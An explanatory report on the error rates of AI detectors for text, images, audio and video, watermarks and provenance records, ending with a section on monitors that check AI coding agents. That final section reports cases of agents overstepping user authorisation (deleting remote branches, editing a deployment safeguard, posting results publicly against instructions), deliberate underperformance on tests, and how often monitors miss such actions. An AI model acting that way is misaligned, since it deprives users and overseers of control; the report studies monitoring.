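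The test was large enough to check a false positive limit of 0.5%, which allows nine false flags in 1,992 passages. Jabarian and Imas also tried a limit of 0.01%, where Pangram still missed only about 1% of the text from most models. But a single false flag in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector could meet that limit only by making no false flags. Even then, a test of this size cannot show that the true rate is below 0.15%.

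Originality.ai flagged 0.3% of the excerpts from novels in Jabarian and Imas's study but 10% of the fiction in Epoch AI's. That gap is far too large to be chance. Jabarian and Imas's excerpts were about twice as long and came from older novels, and Epoch AI tested a later version of the detector. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### What vendors claim

When Turnitin launched its detector, it put the false positive rate at about 1%. Vanderbilt University applied this rate to the 75,000 papers it had run through Turnitin in a year and estimated about 750 false flags. HEPI recounts that the university then switched the detector off. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that Turnitin acknowledged a significantly higher false positive rate for non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300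 words.

HEPI also cites a study that found no false positives in 160 genuine student assignments, as evidence that detectors can work. But a detector with a false positive rate of 1% would flag none of the 160 one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the rate is lower than Turnitin's original figure.

Pangram publishes much more detail. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's description of the model, reports false positive rates for a dozen kinds of human text. The rate was 0.02% on 62,971 pieces of English academic writing, but 0.49% on 12,769 poems. At these rates, if 200 creative writing students each submitted ten poems of their own, the detector would falsely flag about ten of the 2,000 poems. It would probably flag none of 2,000 human-written academic essays.

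Some of Pangram's lowest false positive rates are less certain than they appear. The rate for speeches is 0.00%, but the sample was only 1,058 speeches, so the upper bound is about 0.3%. The 0.02% rate for academic writing is better evidence of a low rate, because about 13 errors in 62,971 texts give an upper bound below 0.04%.

Pangram's figures also come with conditions. The company intends the tool for longer writing in complete sentences, and warns that lists, instructions, reference sections, templated text and dense equations are more likely to produce false positives. It advises users to remove headers and other unnecessary formatting. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that stripping headers and essay questions from the files changed the verdict on 1,015 essays, 865 of them from AI to not AI. An admissions office that uploads files as they arrive may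 get many more flags than a published test would suggest.

The company claims a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000, for the later Pangram 4. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* reports a sample of one million English web texts and a 95% interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%. The usual interval for 41 errors in a million is slightly wider, about 0.003% to 0.0056%. The sample is large enough to support the claim for web text of that kind. To confirm it independently, a tester would need about 73,000 human texts with no false flags.

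The largest test so far that is at least partly independent is smaller than that. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4.1 on 9,687 English documents by human authors, and it flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs. They also removed suspected machine translations and web pages with AI-written summaries attached, which is necessary for a clean test but excludes material that a deployed detector would meet.

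GPTZero and Pangram both advertise false positive rates below 1%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested both on 306 academic abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and found no false positives. The table compares the results on human text. A text counts as flagged only if it received a clear "AI" verdict or, where the researchers used scores, a score of at least 0.5.

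| Test | Human texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Upper bound where no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages | 0 | 0 | 0.6% to 3% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0 | 0.7% | 0.15% |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* | Essays from 2020 to 2022 | up to 0.1% a year | up to 0.3% a year | – |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 documents | 0 | not tested | 0.03% |

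These results support GPTZero's claim of a rate below 1% for ordinary prose. They are consistent with Pangram's claim of 1 in 10,000, but even the largest test only shows a rate below about 1 in 3,200. None of these researchers tested Turnitin, so the evidence for its figure still comes mainly from the company.

Combining the Pangram results would give a tighter bound, but each test used a different version. Pangram released version 3.3 on 13 May 2026 and replaced it twice within five days. The second change altered up to 3% of verdicts, according to the company. Most of those changes may have been improvements, but if one in a hundred had turned a correct "human" verdict into "AI", the false positive rate could have risen by 0.03 percentage points, three times the rate Pangram advertises.

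### From predictability to hard negatives

Much of the distrust of detectors goes back to a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues. The seven detectors they tested wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders.

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that reprints the study, traces the errors to low perplexity. A language model estimates the probability *p* of each word from the words before it. For a text of *N* words,

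perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*).

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Language models and people with a limited English vocabulary both tend to use probable words, so a detector that relies on perplexity alone cannot tell their texts apart.

Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT made their word choices sound more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. So these detectors could be more likely to flag essays people had written alone than essays AI had edited.

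Later detectors tried to avoid flagging text merely because its wording is simple. Some compare the probabilities that different language models assign to the same words. Others are trained classifiers, which can use any pattern in the text.

Changing the method did not by itself solve the problem. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. Of the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, four detectors that use simple word statistics flagged nearly all, Binoculars, which compares two language models, flagged almost none, and the three classifiers flagged 17%, 88% and 93%.

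Park and colleagues used the default settings, so a detector that flags every human manuscript may just have a badly chosen threshold. The results still show that an open detector can be useless on academic writing without adjustment. The study did not include commercial detectors, so it provides little evidence about them.

Pangram attributes its low false positive rate partly to hard-negative mining. A hard negative is a human text that closely resembles AI writing. The developers train a classifier, run it on a large collection of human text, and collect the texts it wrongly flags. They add these to the training data labeled "human", retrain the classifier, and repeat the process.

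The method helps because errors become rare as a detector improves. If a classifier wrongly flags 1 human text in 10,000, a random sample of 100,000 contains only about ten errors it can learn from, while a search of ten million finds about 1,000. But the search can only find errors in the kinds of writing that the developers collected, so the error rate may still be high for people who write in other ways.

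GPTZero still relies on perplexity, yet it made no errors on Epoch AI's human passages. A detector that uses perplexity can therefore have a low false positive rate on well-known authors, at least with a suitable threshold.

General-purpose AI models can now detect AI-written text without special training. Desai and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each document with a plain instruction to judge whether a person or an AI wrote it. Gemini caught 97% of fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged 1 of the 9,687 human documents. With one error, the upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.05%, so the test can't show whether Gemini or Pangram has the lower rate.

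### Do current detectors still make more errors on some writers?

Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flags none of Liang's 91 essays. This is a clear improvement on the 61% reported in 2023, but by the rule of three, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3.3%. The essays have also been public for years, and the company itself warns that developers can easily train on public benchmarks.

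Pangram's false positive rate on English academic writing is 0.02%. To show that the rate for non-native writers is less than twice that, a tester would need to run about 7,500 of their essays and find no false positives. A set of 91 essays is enough to reveal a very high false positive rate like the one found in 2023, but too small to show that the remaining errors are spread equally across groups of writers.

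The admissions study, which found no gap between domestic and international applicants, has a similar weakness. Only 1,580 applicants reported an English test score over all six years. If half of them applied before ChatGPT's release, GPTZero's average false positive rate of 0.8% of applicants would mean about six false flags in that half. Even if their false positive rate were twice that of other applicants, the difference would be hard to distinguish from chance.

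Pangram reports that version 3.3 of its detector makes slightly more false positives than its predecessor on human text that has passed through Google Translate. The published rate is 0.17%, or one error in 600 academic texts, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%. It is debatable whether these flags are false, since a machine chose the English words, but a student who wrote the original text in Korean would probably consider them false.

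Human editing also affects scores. Park and colleagues compared the original and professionally edited versions of 135,389 manuscripts, so the style changed while the author and content stayed the same. On the earlier manuscripts, editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25% to 32% but lowered that of the classifier MAGE from 17% to 8%. Professional editing can therefore make a false positive more or less likely, depending on the detector.

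There is less evidence on neurodivergent writers. Autistic students and academics have reported false accusations, and Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flags autistic writers more often. They collected about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and others from general forums with similar posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%.

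The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much older model. The forum someone posts in also doesn't reliably show whether they are autistic, and some of the newer posts may contain AI text. The study doesn't show how Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin perform on autistic writers' text, but it is a good reason to run the same comparison on them.

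In a 2023 survey that Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said they had been falsely accused of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. Some of these accusations may have started with a teacher's suspicion rather than a detector, so a more accurate detector would not necessarily prevent them.

### When a person and an AI both wrote the text

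All of these rates are based on the assumption that each text has one author, either a person or an AI. Many students now write a draft and ask an AI system to improve it. Whether a flag on such an essay is false depends on what the flag is supposed to mean.

Karr and colleagues had the model Gemini 3 Flash rewrite each of their abstracts to improve the prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and GPTZero flagged 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. For rewritten abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. They describe this as the risk of a false positive for honest writers who use AI to edit. But their prompt asked for a rewrite that sounded more human, not for grammar corrections, and many universities would not allow such a rewrite.

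An invented example shows how much the definition matters. Suppose students submit 1,000 papers, of which they wrote 800 unaided, wrote 100 and then had an AI rewrite them, and had an AI write the other 100 entirely. If the detector flags papers at the rates Karr and colleagues found for Pangram on the older abstracts, it will flag none of the unaided papers, 64 of the rewritten ones and 97 of the AI-written ones.

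| | If rewritten papers count as human | If rewritten papers count as AI |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 64 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 7.1% (64 of 900) | 0% (0 of 800) |
| Precision | 60% (97 of 161) | 100% (161 of 161) |
| Recall | 97% (97 of 100) | 81% (161 of 200) |

The same detector flags the same papers in both columns. A vendor that counts rewritten papers as AI can truthfully report no false positives, but at a university that permits such rewriting, 40% of the flags would fall on students who followed the rules.

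Vendors and researchers define the boundary between human and AI text differently. Pangram 3.3 scores each text from 0 to 1 for AI assistance and groups the scores into four bands: human, lightly assisted, moderately assisted and AI. GPTZero's "AI" label includes human text that an AI has rewritten. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, even though the lightest edits in one benchmark changed a median of only 2% of the words. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on AI-edited text, because a correct answer under Pangram's definition would be an error under the benchmarks' definition.

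Pangram labeled about 0.1% of the real 2022 admissions essays "AI", but it flagged 2.8% when "mixed" also counted. A university that treats "mixed" as evidence of misconduct therefore cannot rely on a false positive rate that the vendor measured for "AI" alone.

Detectors also disagree more about published text of unknown origin than they do in controlled tests. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares Pangram's and GPTZero's labels for 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labeled AI and half human. The two detectors disagreed on 118, even with GPTZero's "mixed" label counted as AI. For 108 of those, Pangram's label was AI and GPTZero's was human. Nobody knows how the journalists wrote these 108 articles, so they could be Pangram's false positives, GPTZero's misses, or articles with some AI editing that the two products classify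 differently.

Pangram flagged 15% of the unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. AI assistance is a more likely explanation for most of these flags than bias against the humanities, unless the usual style in theology and political science has changed a great deal since 2015. Karr and colleagues found that long words and academic vocabulary go with higher scores, which might suggest such a bias, but Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in those two fields, so the false positive rate for their usual style was at most about 2%. The scores do not show whether the scholars asked an AI system to write the abstract or only to improve their English.

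## Detectors and watermarks for images, audio and video

The best text detectors now wrongly flag fewer than 1% of human texts. At their default thresholds, many detectors for images, audio and video wrongly flag 10% or more of the genuine items people share online. Watermark readers can have a far lower false positive rate, but they detect only media from generators that add the watermark.

### How classifiers recognise synthetic media

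Most of these classifiers learn from labeled examples, as text detectors do. An image classifier processes the pixels directly or through a general-purpose vision model. Many audio classifiers work on a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, while others use the raw sound wave. Video classifiers can also use changes from frame to frame, or a mismatch between a speaker's lips and voice.

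Another type of image detector relies on the autoencoder, a component that many generators use to turn a compressed form of a picture into pixels. Passing a generated picture through the same autoencoder again changes it very little, while a real photograph usually changes more. The detector flags images that change too little.

*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) shows how closely this method depends on the exact generator. The open image generator SDXL has two published versions of its autoencoder that differ only slightly. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real photographs, the detector caught every SDXL image in the test when it used one version. When it used the other, it caught 7% or 31%, depending on how Pandey matched the sizes of the photographs. A small update to a generator could therefore make such a detector almost useless.

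The method's typical false positive is a slightly blurred photograph, which also changes very little because it has little fine detail to lose. AEROBLADE, an earlier detector of this type, flagged 48% of slightly blurred real photographs at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Pandey's detector flagged only 5% of them, because its training data included blurred photographs labeled as real. When trained without those photographs, it flagged 30%.

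### Why benchmark results do not carry over

Benchmarks usually contain files straight from a camera or a generator. Photographs in circulation have passed through phones, messaging apps and social networks, which shrink and recompress them. Compression discards fine detail, which often contains the traces that detectors use. In Pandey's tests, a single resize and JPEG save, or a mild blur, lowered trained detectors' recall by 19 to 27 percentage points. Playing a voice through a loudspeaker and recording it again can similarly reduce an audio detector's performance, because it removes some frequencies and adds the echo of the room.

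Processing can also make genuine images look generated. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) put real and AI images through random chains of up to five ordinary and unusual changes, such as blur, recompression and colour shifts. Detectors generally then missed more AI images and flagged more real ones, and the false positives accounted for much of the decline in performance. One detector, RINE, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 on an older benchmark but 0.44 on the hardest processed images, which is slightly worse than guessing.

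The default threshold can fail even when the scores remain useful. Another detector in the same study still scored most images from one generator above real ones, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught only 35% of that generator's images. A lower threshold would have caught more, but the user would need similar real images to measure how many false positives it would add.

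New generators cause further errors. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on suspicious media shared during 2024. Two open-source video detectors were on average about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora. Training them on part of the collection cut the gap to about 5%. Ordinary editing also caused errors. Background music lowered the accuracy of audio detectors by about 18%, mainly because they missed more fake voices.

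Some benchmark results are poor evidence of a detector's accuracy. In Chameleon, a widely used collection of realistic AI images, all 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, while Pandey found that only 1 of the 11,170 AI images is. A program that checked only the width would classify almost every image correctly.

### False positive rates on media in circulation

Chandra and colleagues took most of their items from TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists and the public could submit items they suspected were AI-generated. Human analysts looked for the original source or for signs of AI, and excluded items they could not classify. The table shows results for three open-source detectors per medium at their default settings, and for the most accurate commercial detector.

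| Medium | Open-source false positive rates | Best commercial false positive rate | Best commercial recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 22%, 83%, 99% | about 4% | 79% |
| Audio | 36%, 63%, 100% | about 7% | 84% |
| Video | 31%, 33%, 39% | about 21% | 77% |

The study does not list false positive rates for the commercial detectors, but they can be calculated from its other figures. For images, a recall of 79% on 1,208 fakes means about 954 fakes were correctly flagged. A precision of 97% then implies that about 30 genuine images were wrongly flagged, or 4% of the 767 genuine images.

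In this test, 61% of the images were fake. If a platform ran the same detector on a set of images that was 1% fake, only about 17% of its flags would be correct.

These rates probably overstate the errors on ordinary uploads, because people had submitted the genuine items as suspicious. They are more relevant to newsrooms, which check that sort of material. The commercial audio result may be too favourable. When analysts could not trace a recording, they labeled it fake only if it sounded wrong and at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the labels depended partly on the detectors being tested.

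The open-source results also depend on tuning. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retrained one of the simple image methods with better settings and raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%, close to that of the best commercial detectors. An organisation that downloads an open detector and runs it unchanged would get the much worse rates in the table.

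*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that covers only images. It uses 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many alongside news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The study tested ten specialised visual detectors at a threshold of 0.5, and two groups of multimodal models, which process both images and text. The table shows selected results. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is recall divided by the false positive rate.

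| Detector | False positive rate | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeVLM (multimodal, specialised) | 49.5% | 66.5% | 1.3 |
| CO-SPY (visual) | 26.5% | 33.5% | 1.3 |
| PGC (visual) | 14.6% | 15.5% | 1.1 |
| B-Free (visual) | 3.1% | 36.3% | 12 |
| PE-518 (visual) | 1.7% | 22.8% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol (general-purpose) | 1.7% | 40.5% | 24 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (general-purpose) | 1.6% | 60.0% | 38 |

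A flag from PGC is almost no evidence that an image is AI-generated, because PGC flags real and AI images about equally often. On average, the ten visual detectors wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs and caught only 28% of the AI images. The eight general-purpose models wrongly flagged 5.6% and caught 52% on average.

The general-purpose models may owe part of their lead to knowledge of events. One of them, Kimi-K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the real fire. Such knowledge won't help with a photograph of something that happened an hour ago, and it could lead a model to reject a genuine picture of an unlikely event.

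Even at Gemini's 1.6%, the best result here, a platform that checked 10 million genuine photographs a day would wrongly flag about 160,000 of them. That rate comes from 10 false flags in 638 photographs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.9%. The photographs came from only 89 web pages, which makes the range wider still if errors cluster by source.

Test results are more consistent for misses than for false positives. All ten visual detectors caught far fewer AI images in *WildAIGC-Bench* than on older benchmarks, but half of them wrongly flagged a smaller share of genuine photographs. Gushchin and colleagues found a rise in false positives, but they had processed their images more heavily than most photographs in the news. A platform therefore can't take its false positive rate from either study, and would need to measure it on its own uploads.

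### A watermark as a hypothesis test

A watermark reader has an easier task because the company that made the generator chose the signal to look for. Google's SynthID uses one neural network to make tiny changes to an image's pixels and another to detect them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

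A simplified watermark shows how to calculate the false positive rate. Suppose the generator hides a secret pattern of 100 bits, each 0 or 1, in every image. The reader extracts 100 bits from an image and counts how many match the pattern. In an unmarked image each bit should match by luck half the time, as with a coin toss. With *n* bits, the number of matches then has a mean of *n*/2 and a standard deviation of √*n*/2, which is 50 and 5 for 100 bits. If *k* bits match, the image's distance from the mean in standard deviations is

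*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2).

This is a hypothesis test. The starting hypothesis is that the image has no watermark, and the reader rejects it only if that many matches would be very unlikely by chance. The table gives that probability, calculated from the normal distribution.

| Cut-off | Matching bits needed | Chance for an unmarked image | False flags in a billion unmarked images |
|---|---|---|---|
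| 3 standard deviations | 65 | 1 in 740 | 1.3 million |
| 4 standard deviations | 70 | 3 in 100,000 | 32,000 |
| 5 standard deviations | 75 | 3 in 10 million | 290 |
| 6 standard deviations | 80 | 1 in a billion | 1 |

With exactly 100 coin tosses, the chance of 70 or more matches is slightly higher, at about 4 in 100,000. Both figures are far below the image classifiers' false positive rates, and the watermark's rate should be the same for blurred and sharp photographs. An operator can lower it further by raising the cut-off, but the detector will then miss more watermarked images that someone has cropped or compressed.

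### When the calculation fails

This calculation assumes that the bits a reader extracts from unmarked images behave like fair, independent coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues warn that they usually do not. Small departures from this assumption can greatly change the false-positive rate when the cut-off is this far from the mean. If each pair of bits had a correlation of 0.007, the standard deviation would rise from 5 to about 6.5. A cut-off of 70 matches would then be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the reader would flag about a million of the billion unmarked images instead of 32,000.

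SynthID's designers therefore measure the rate instead of assuming it. They score *n* images that they know to be unmarked, and compare each new image with them:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked images with at least as high a score) / (*n* + 1).

If the reader flags only images with *p* at or below 0.001, its false positive rate is at most 0.1%. This bound assumes that new images resemble the ones in the collection, but it needs no assumption about bits. With *n* unmarked images, the smallest possible *p* is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a false positive limit of 3 in 100,000 requires more than 30,000 unmarked images.

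Testing for many patterns at once also raises the false positive rate. Suppose a company gives each of 1,000 customers a different 100-bit pattern, and its reader checks an image against all of them. With a cut-off of 4 standard deviations, the chance that an unmarked image matches at least one pattern is about 3%, compared with 3 in 100,000 for a single pattern. Searching a database of known AI images for close matches has a similar weakness. Gowal and colleagues, who considered this method, note that false positives increase as the database grows.

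Google's own test of SynthID-O, a version of SynthID it offers to partners, set the false positive rate at 0.1%. The watermark reader detected 99.98% of marked images after 30 kinds of everyday editing at random strengths, and 99.7% when every edit was at its most severe. The best of seven competing readers detected 91% and 83%, respectively. A false positive rate of 0.1% would mean a million false flags in a billion unmarked images. The test used 10,000 images, too few to show how well the reader works at a much stricter threshold.

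A correctly detected watermark can still mislead. It shows that a certain company's tool processed the image, but the image may be a genuine photograph that someone retouched. Someone may also have deliberately copied the watermark onto a genuine photograph, which a later section covers.

### Signed records and missing marks

Signed provenance records don't rely on statistics. Under C2PA, the industry standard behind Content Credentials, a camera, editing program or AI generator writes a record of how it made or changed a file. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has altered the file or the record since it was signed, the check fails.

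A valid signature almost never occurs by chance, but it only proves who signed the record, which can still be wrong. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen that shows an AI image. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service after a photographer showed that a flaw in one of its cameras could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon then revoked the certificates it had issued, which also weakened the evidence for genuine photographs that relied on them.

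A missing watermark or provenance record does not prove that an image is real, because many generators add no readable mark and many websites and apps remove metadata automatically. It does not suggest that the image is fake either, since most cameras do not write a provenance record.

Suppose AI made 20% of the images that a newsroom checks, and half of those carry a mark that the newsroom's software can detect. If the software finds no mark in an image, the odds that AI made it halve, and the probability falls from 20% to about 11%. That is still too high to publish the image as genuine on this evidence alone.

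### Genuine pictures labeled as AI

Meta began adding a "Made with AI" label to images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in May 2024, relying largely on metadata that AI tools write into files. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found it on his photograph of a basketball game and suspected that a change to Adobe's cropping tool had caused it. Others reported that merely removing a speck of dust with an AI-assisted tool triggered the label.

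In July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info". The metadata often correctly recorded that someone had used an AI tool, but the old wording suggested that AI had created the whole picture, so a better detector would not have solved the problem. In September Meta moved the label into a menu for images that AI had only edited, and kept it in plain view for fully generated ones.

Pinterest introduced an "AI modified" label in 2025. It applies the label using a classifier as well as metadata, so it can also mislabel images made and edited without AI tools. Artists have complained that Pinterest labeled work they made by hand. Pinterest lets them appeal, but this leaves the people it has mislabeled to find the errors.

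Other users are unlikely to spot such errors by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people sorted difficult portraits into real and AI-generated and were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

### When people dismiss real evidence as fake

Wrongly labeling a news photograph as AI-generated can discredit evidence of a real event. In October 2023, after the Hamas attack, the Israeli government published a photograph of a child's burned body. AI or Not, a commercial detector, labeled the picture AI-generated, and people shared the result as proof of a hoax. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics, examined the photograph and found no sign that AI had made it.

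People who want to discredit a genuine recording can also run it through several detectors and publish only a result that flags it as fake. The best commercial video detector in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* wrongly flagged about 21% of genuine videos. If five detectors each had that rate and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag on a genuine video would be 69%. Shared weaknesses between detectors would lower the figure, but it would still be well above 21%.

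People sometimes dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated without using a detector. In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag from an upper White House window. The president's press office indicated that the video was real and that a contractor had been doing maintenance. President Trump nevertheless told reporters that it was probably AI-generated, and added that he might blame AI if something really bad happened. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the way genuine recordings become easier to deny as deepfakes become better known. Detectors could counter such denials only if their false positive rates are low enough for people to trust a result of "real" and to doubt a lone result of "fake".

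### What EU law asks

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places its main duties on the companies that make and use generators. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the original, so many photographs like those that Meta mislabeled should not need marking.

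Organisations that publish AI content have a separate duty to clearly label deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*.

These rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). Generators already on the market apparently had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, which would explain why BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* describes the marking duty as new on that date.

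The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a first section that commits providers to measures for marking and detection. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that the code does not prescribe a single marking technique. A platform may therefore need to check each file for several kinds of mark.

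The Act itself sets no maximum false positive rate for detectors. Its marking duty also does not apply to companies that sell classifiers but generate no content, so a school or newsroom that buys a classifier still has to ask for its error rates or measure them.

If the law works, a missing mark will become better evidence that an image is not AI-generated. In the newsroom example, if 90% of AI images carried a readable mark, instead of half, finding no mark would lower the probability of AI from 20% to about 2%. This would apply to images in general, but much less to deliberate fakes, because a forger can remove the mark or use a generator that never adds one.

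## Monitors that watch AI agents at work

An agent monitor checks actions, sometimes before they happen, whereas detectors for text, images and sound check finished items. The monitor has to determine whether the user would have allowed each action.

### What a monitor sees and when it acts

A session with a coding agent leaves a record of the user's instructions, the agent's written reasoning (its chain of thought), the commands it issued and their results. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests monitors that see different parts of this record. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better overall than those that saw only actions and outputs. For instance, the reasoning may show whether a model deliberately did badly on a test, which is hard to tell from its actions.

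An agent's reasoning can also cause false flags. On a set of impossible coding tasks, the monitor wrongly flagged some runs by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because their reasoning included shortcuts that the model had tried and then removed.

Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user approved. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses but made the monitor block actions that users had plainly asked for. These results can be consistent with OpenAI's, because some of OpenAI's tests concern hidden motives, which an agent's reasoning can reveal. Anthropic's monitor mostly checks whether the user permitted an action, and the agent's opinion is poor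 evidence of that.

Monitors also differ in when they act. Anthropic's monitor and OpenAI's Auto-review, which judges requests to act outside the sandbox, check an action before it runs, so a false flag delays the action and a miss lets it through. OpenAI's misalignment monitor for GPT-6 Astra runs alongside the agent and can pause or end the conversation, but some harm may already have happened by then. Other monitors review sessions after they end, when the whole record is available but it is too late to prevent harm.

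A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a problem that appears only across a sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked alone for long periods and sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but led towards a result nobody would have approved. The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. It can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume the session if the alarm was false.

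### Why misbehaviour is hard to label

In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The same command would have been correct if the user had named those remote branches.

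If it is unclear whether the user authorised an action, it counts as unauthorised under auto mode's rules. This includes anything the agent chooses for itself, until the user approves it. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction. The monitor also needs information that is not in the command. For example, uploading code is routine if the destination is the team's private repository but a leak if it is a public one, so Anthropic later gave the monitor information about who can see the destination.

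Instructions can also conflict. A user told OpenAI's long-running model to post the results of a benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which were to submit results publicly on GitHub.

Even a flag for serious misbehaviour can be disputed. In one example from the system card, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to deploy urgent changes to production directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so the model edited the deployment script to make an exception. The monitor rated this at severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, a level reserved for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Because the user had asked for the deployment, whether the flag was false depends on whether that request also covered changing the safeguard.

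A published false positive rate for an agent monitor depends partly on who decided what the agent was allowed to do. In some of OpenAI's tests, the monitor and the grader that supplied the correct answers disagreed about which file operation needed the user's consent, so an error in such a test can be a disagreement about the rules.

### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode handles each action in the following order.

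1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without a check. So do actions that the user has allowed in advance, unless the permission is so broad that it would let the agent run any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and file operations outside the project. A language model first answers yes or no without reasoning.
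4. If the answer is to block, the model looks at the same record again and reasons before it decides.
5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over.

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates on three sets of actions.

| | False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
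|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage sees only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove flags but never add them. On these figures, it cleared about 95% of the false flags and 11% of the correct ones. (A later section covers the arithmetic of such cascades.)

The 17% miss rate is about 9 of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

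### What the 0.4% counts

Anthropic describes the 10,000 items as real tool calls by its employees but does not say whether they include calls that skip the monitor, such as file reads. If a user's agent makes 1,000 harmless calls and 300 of them reach the monitor, the user should expect about one false block when the 0.4% rate applies only to calls the monitor judges, or four when it applies to all calls.

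The description also omits how anyone established that the 10,000 calls were harmless. A rate of 0.4% means about 40 were blocked, and if a few of those were dangerous, the true false positive rate is slightly lower.

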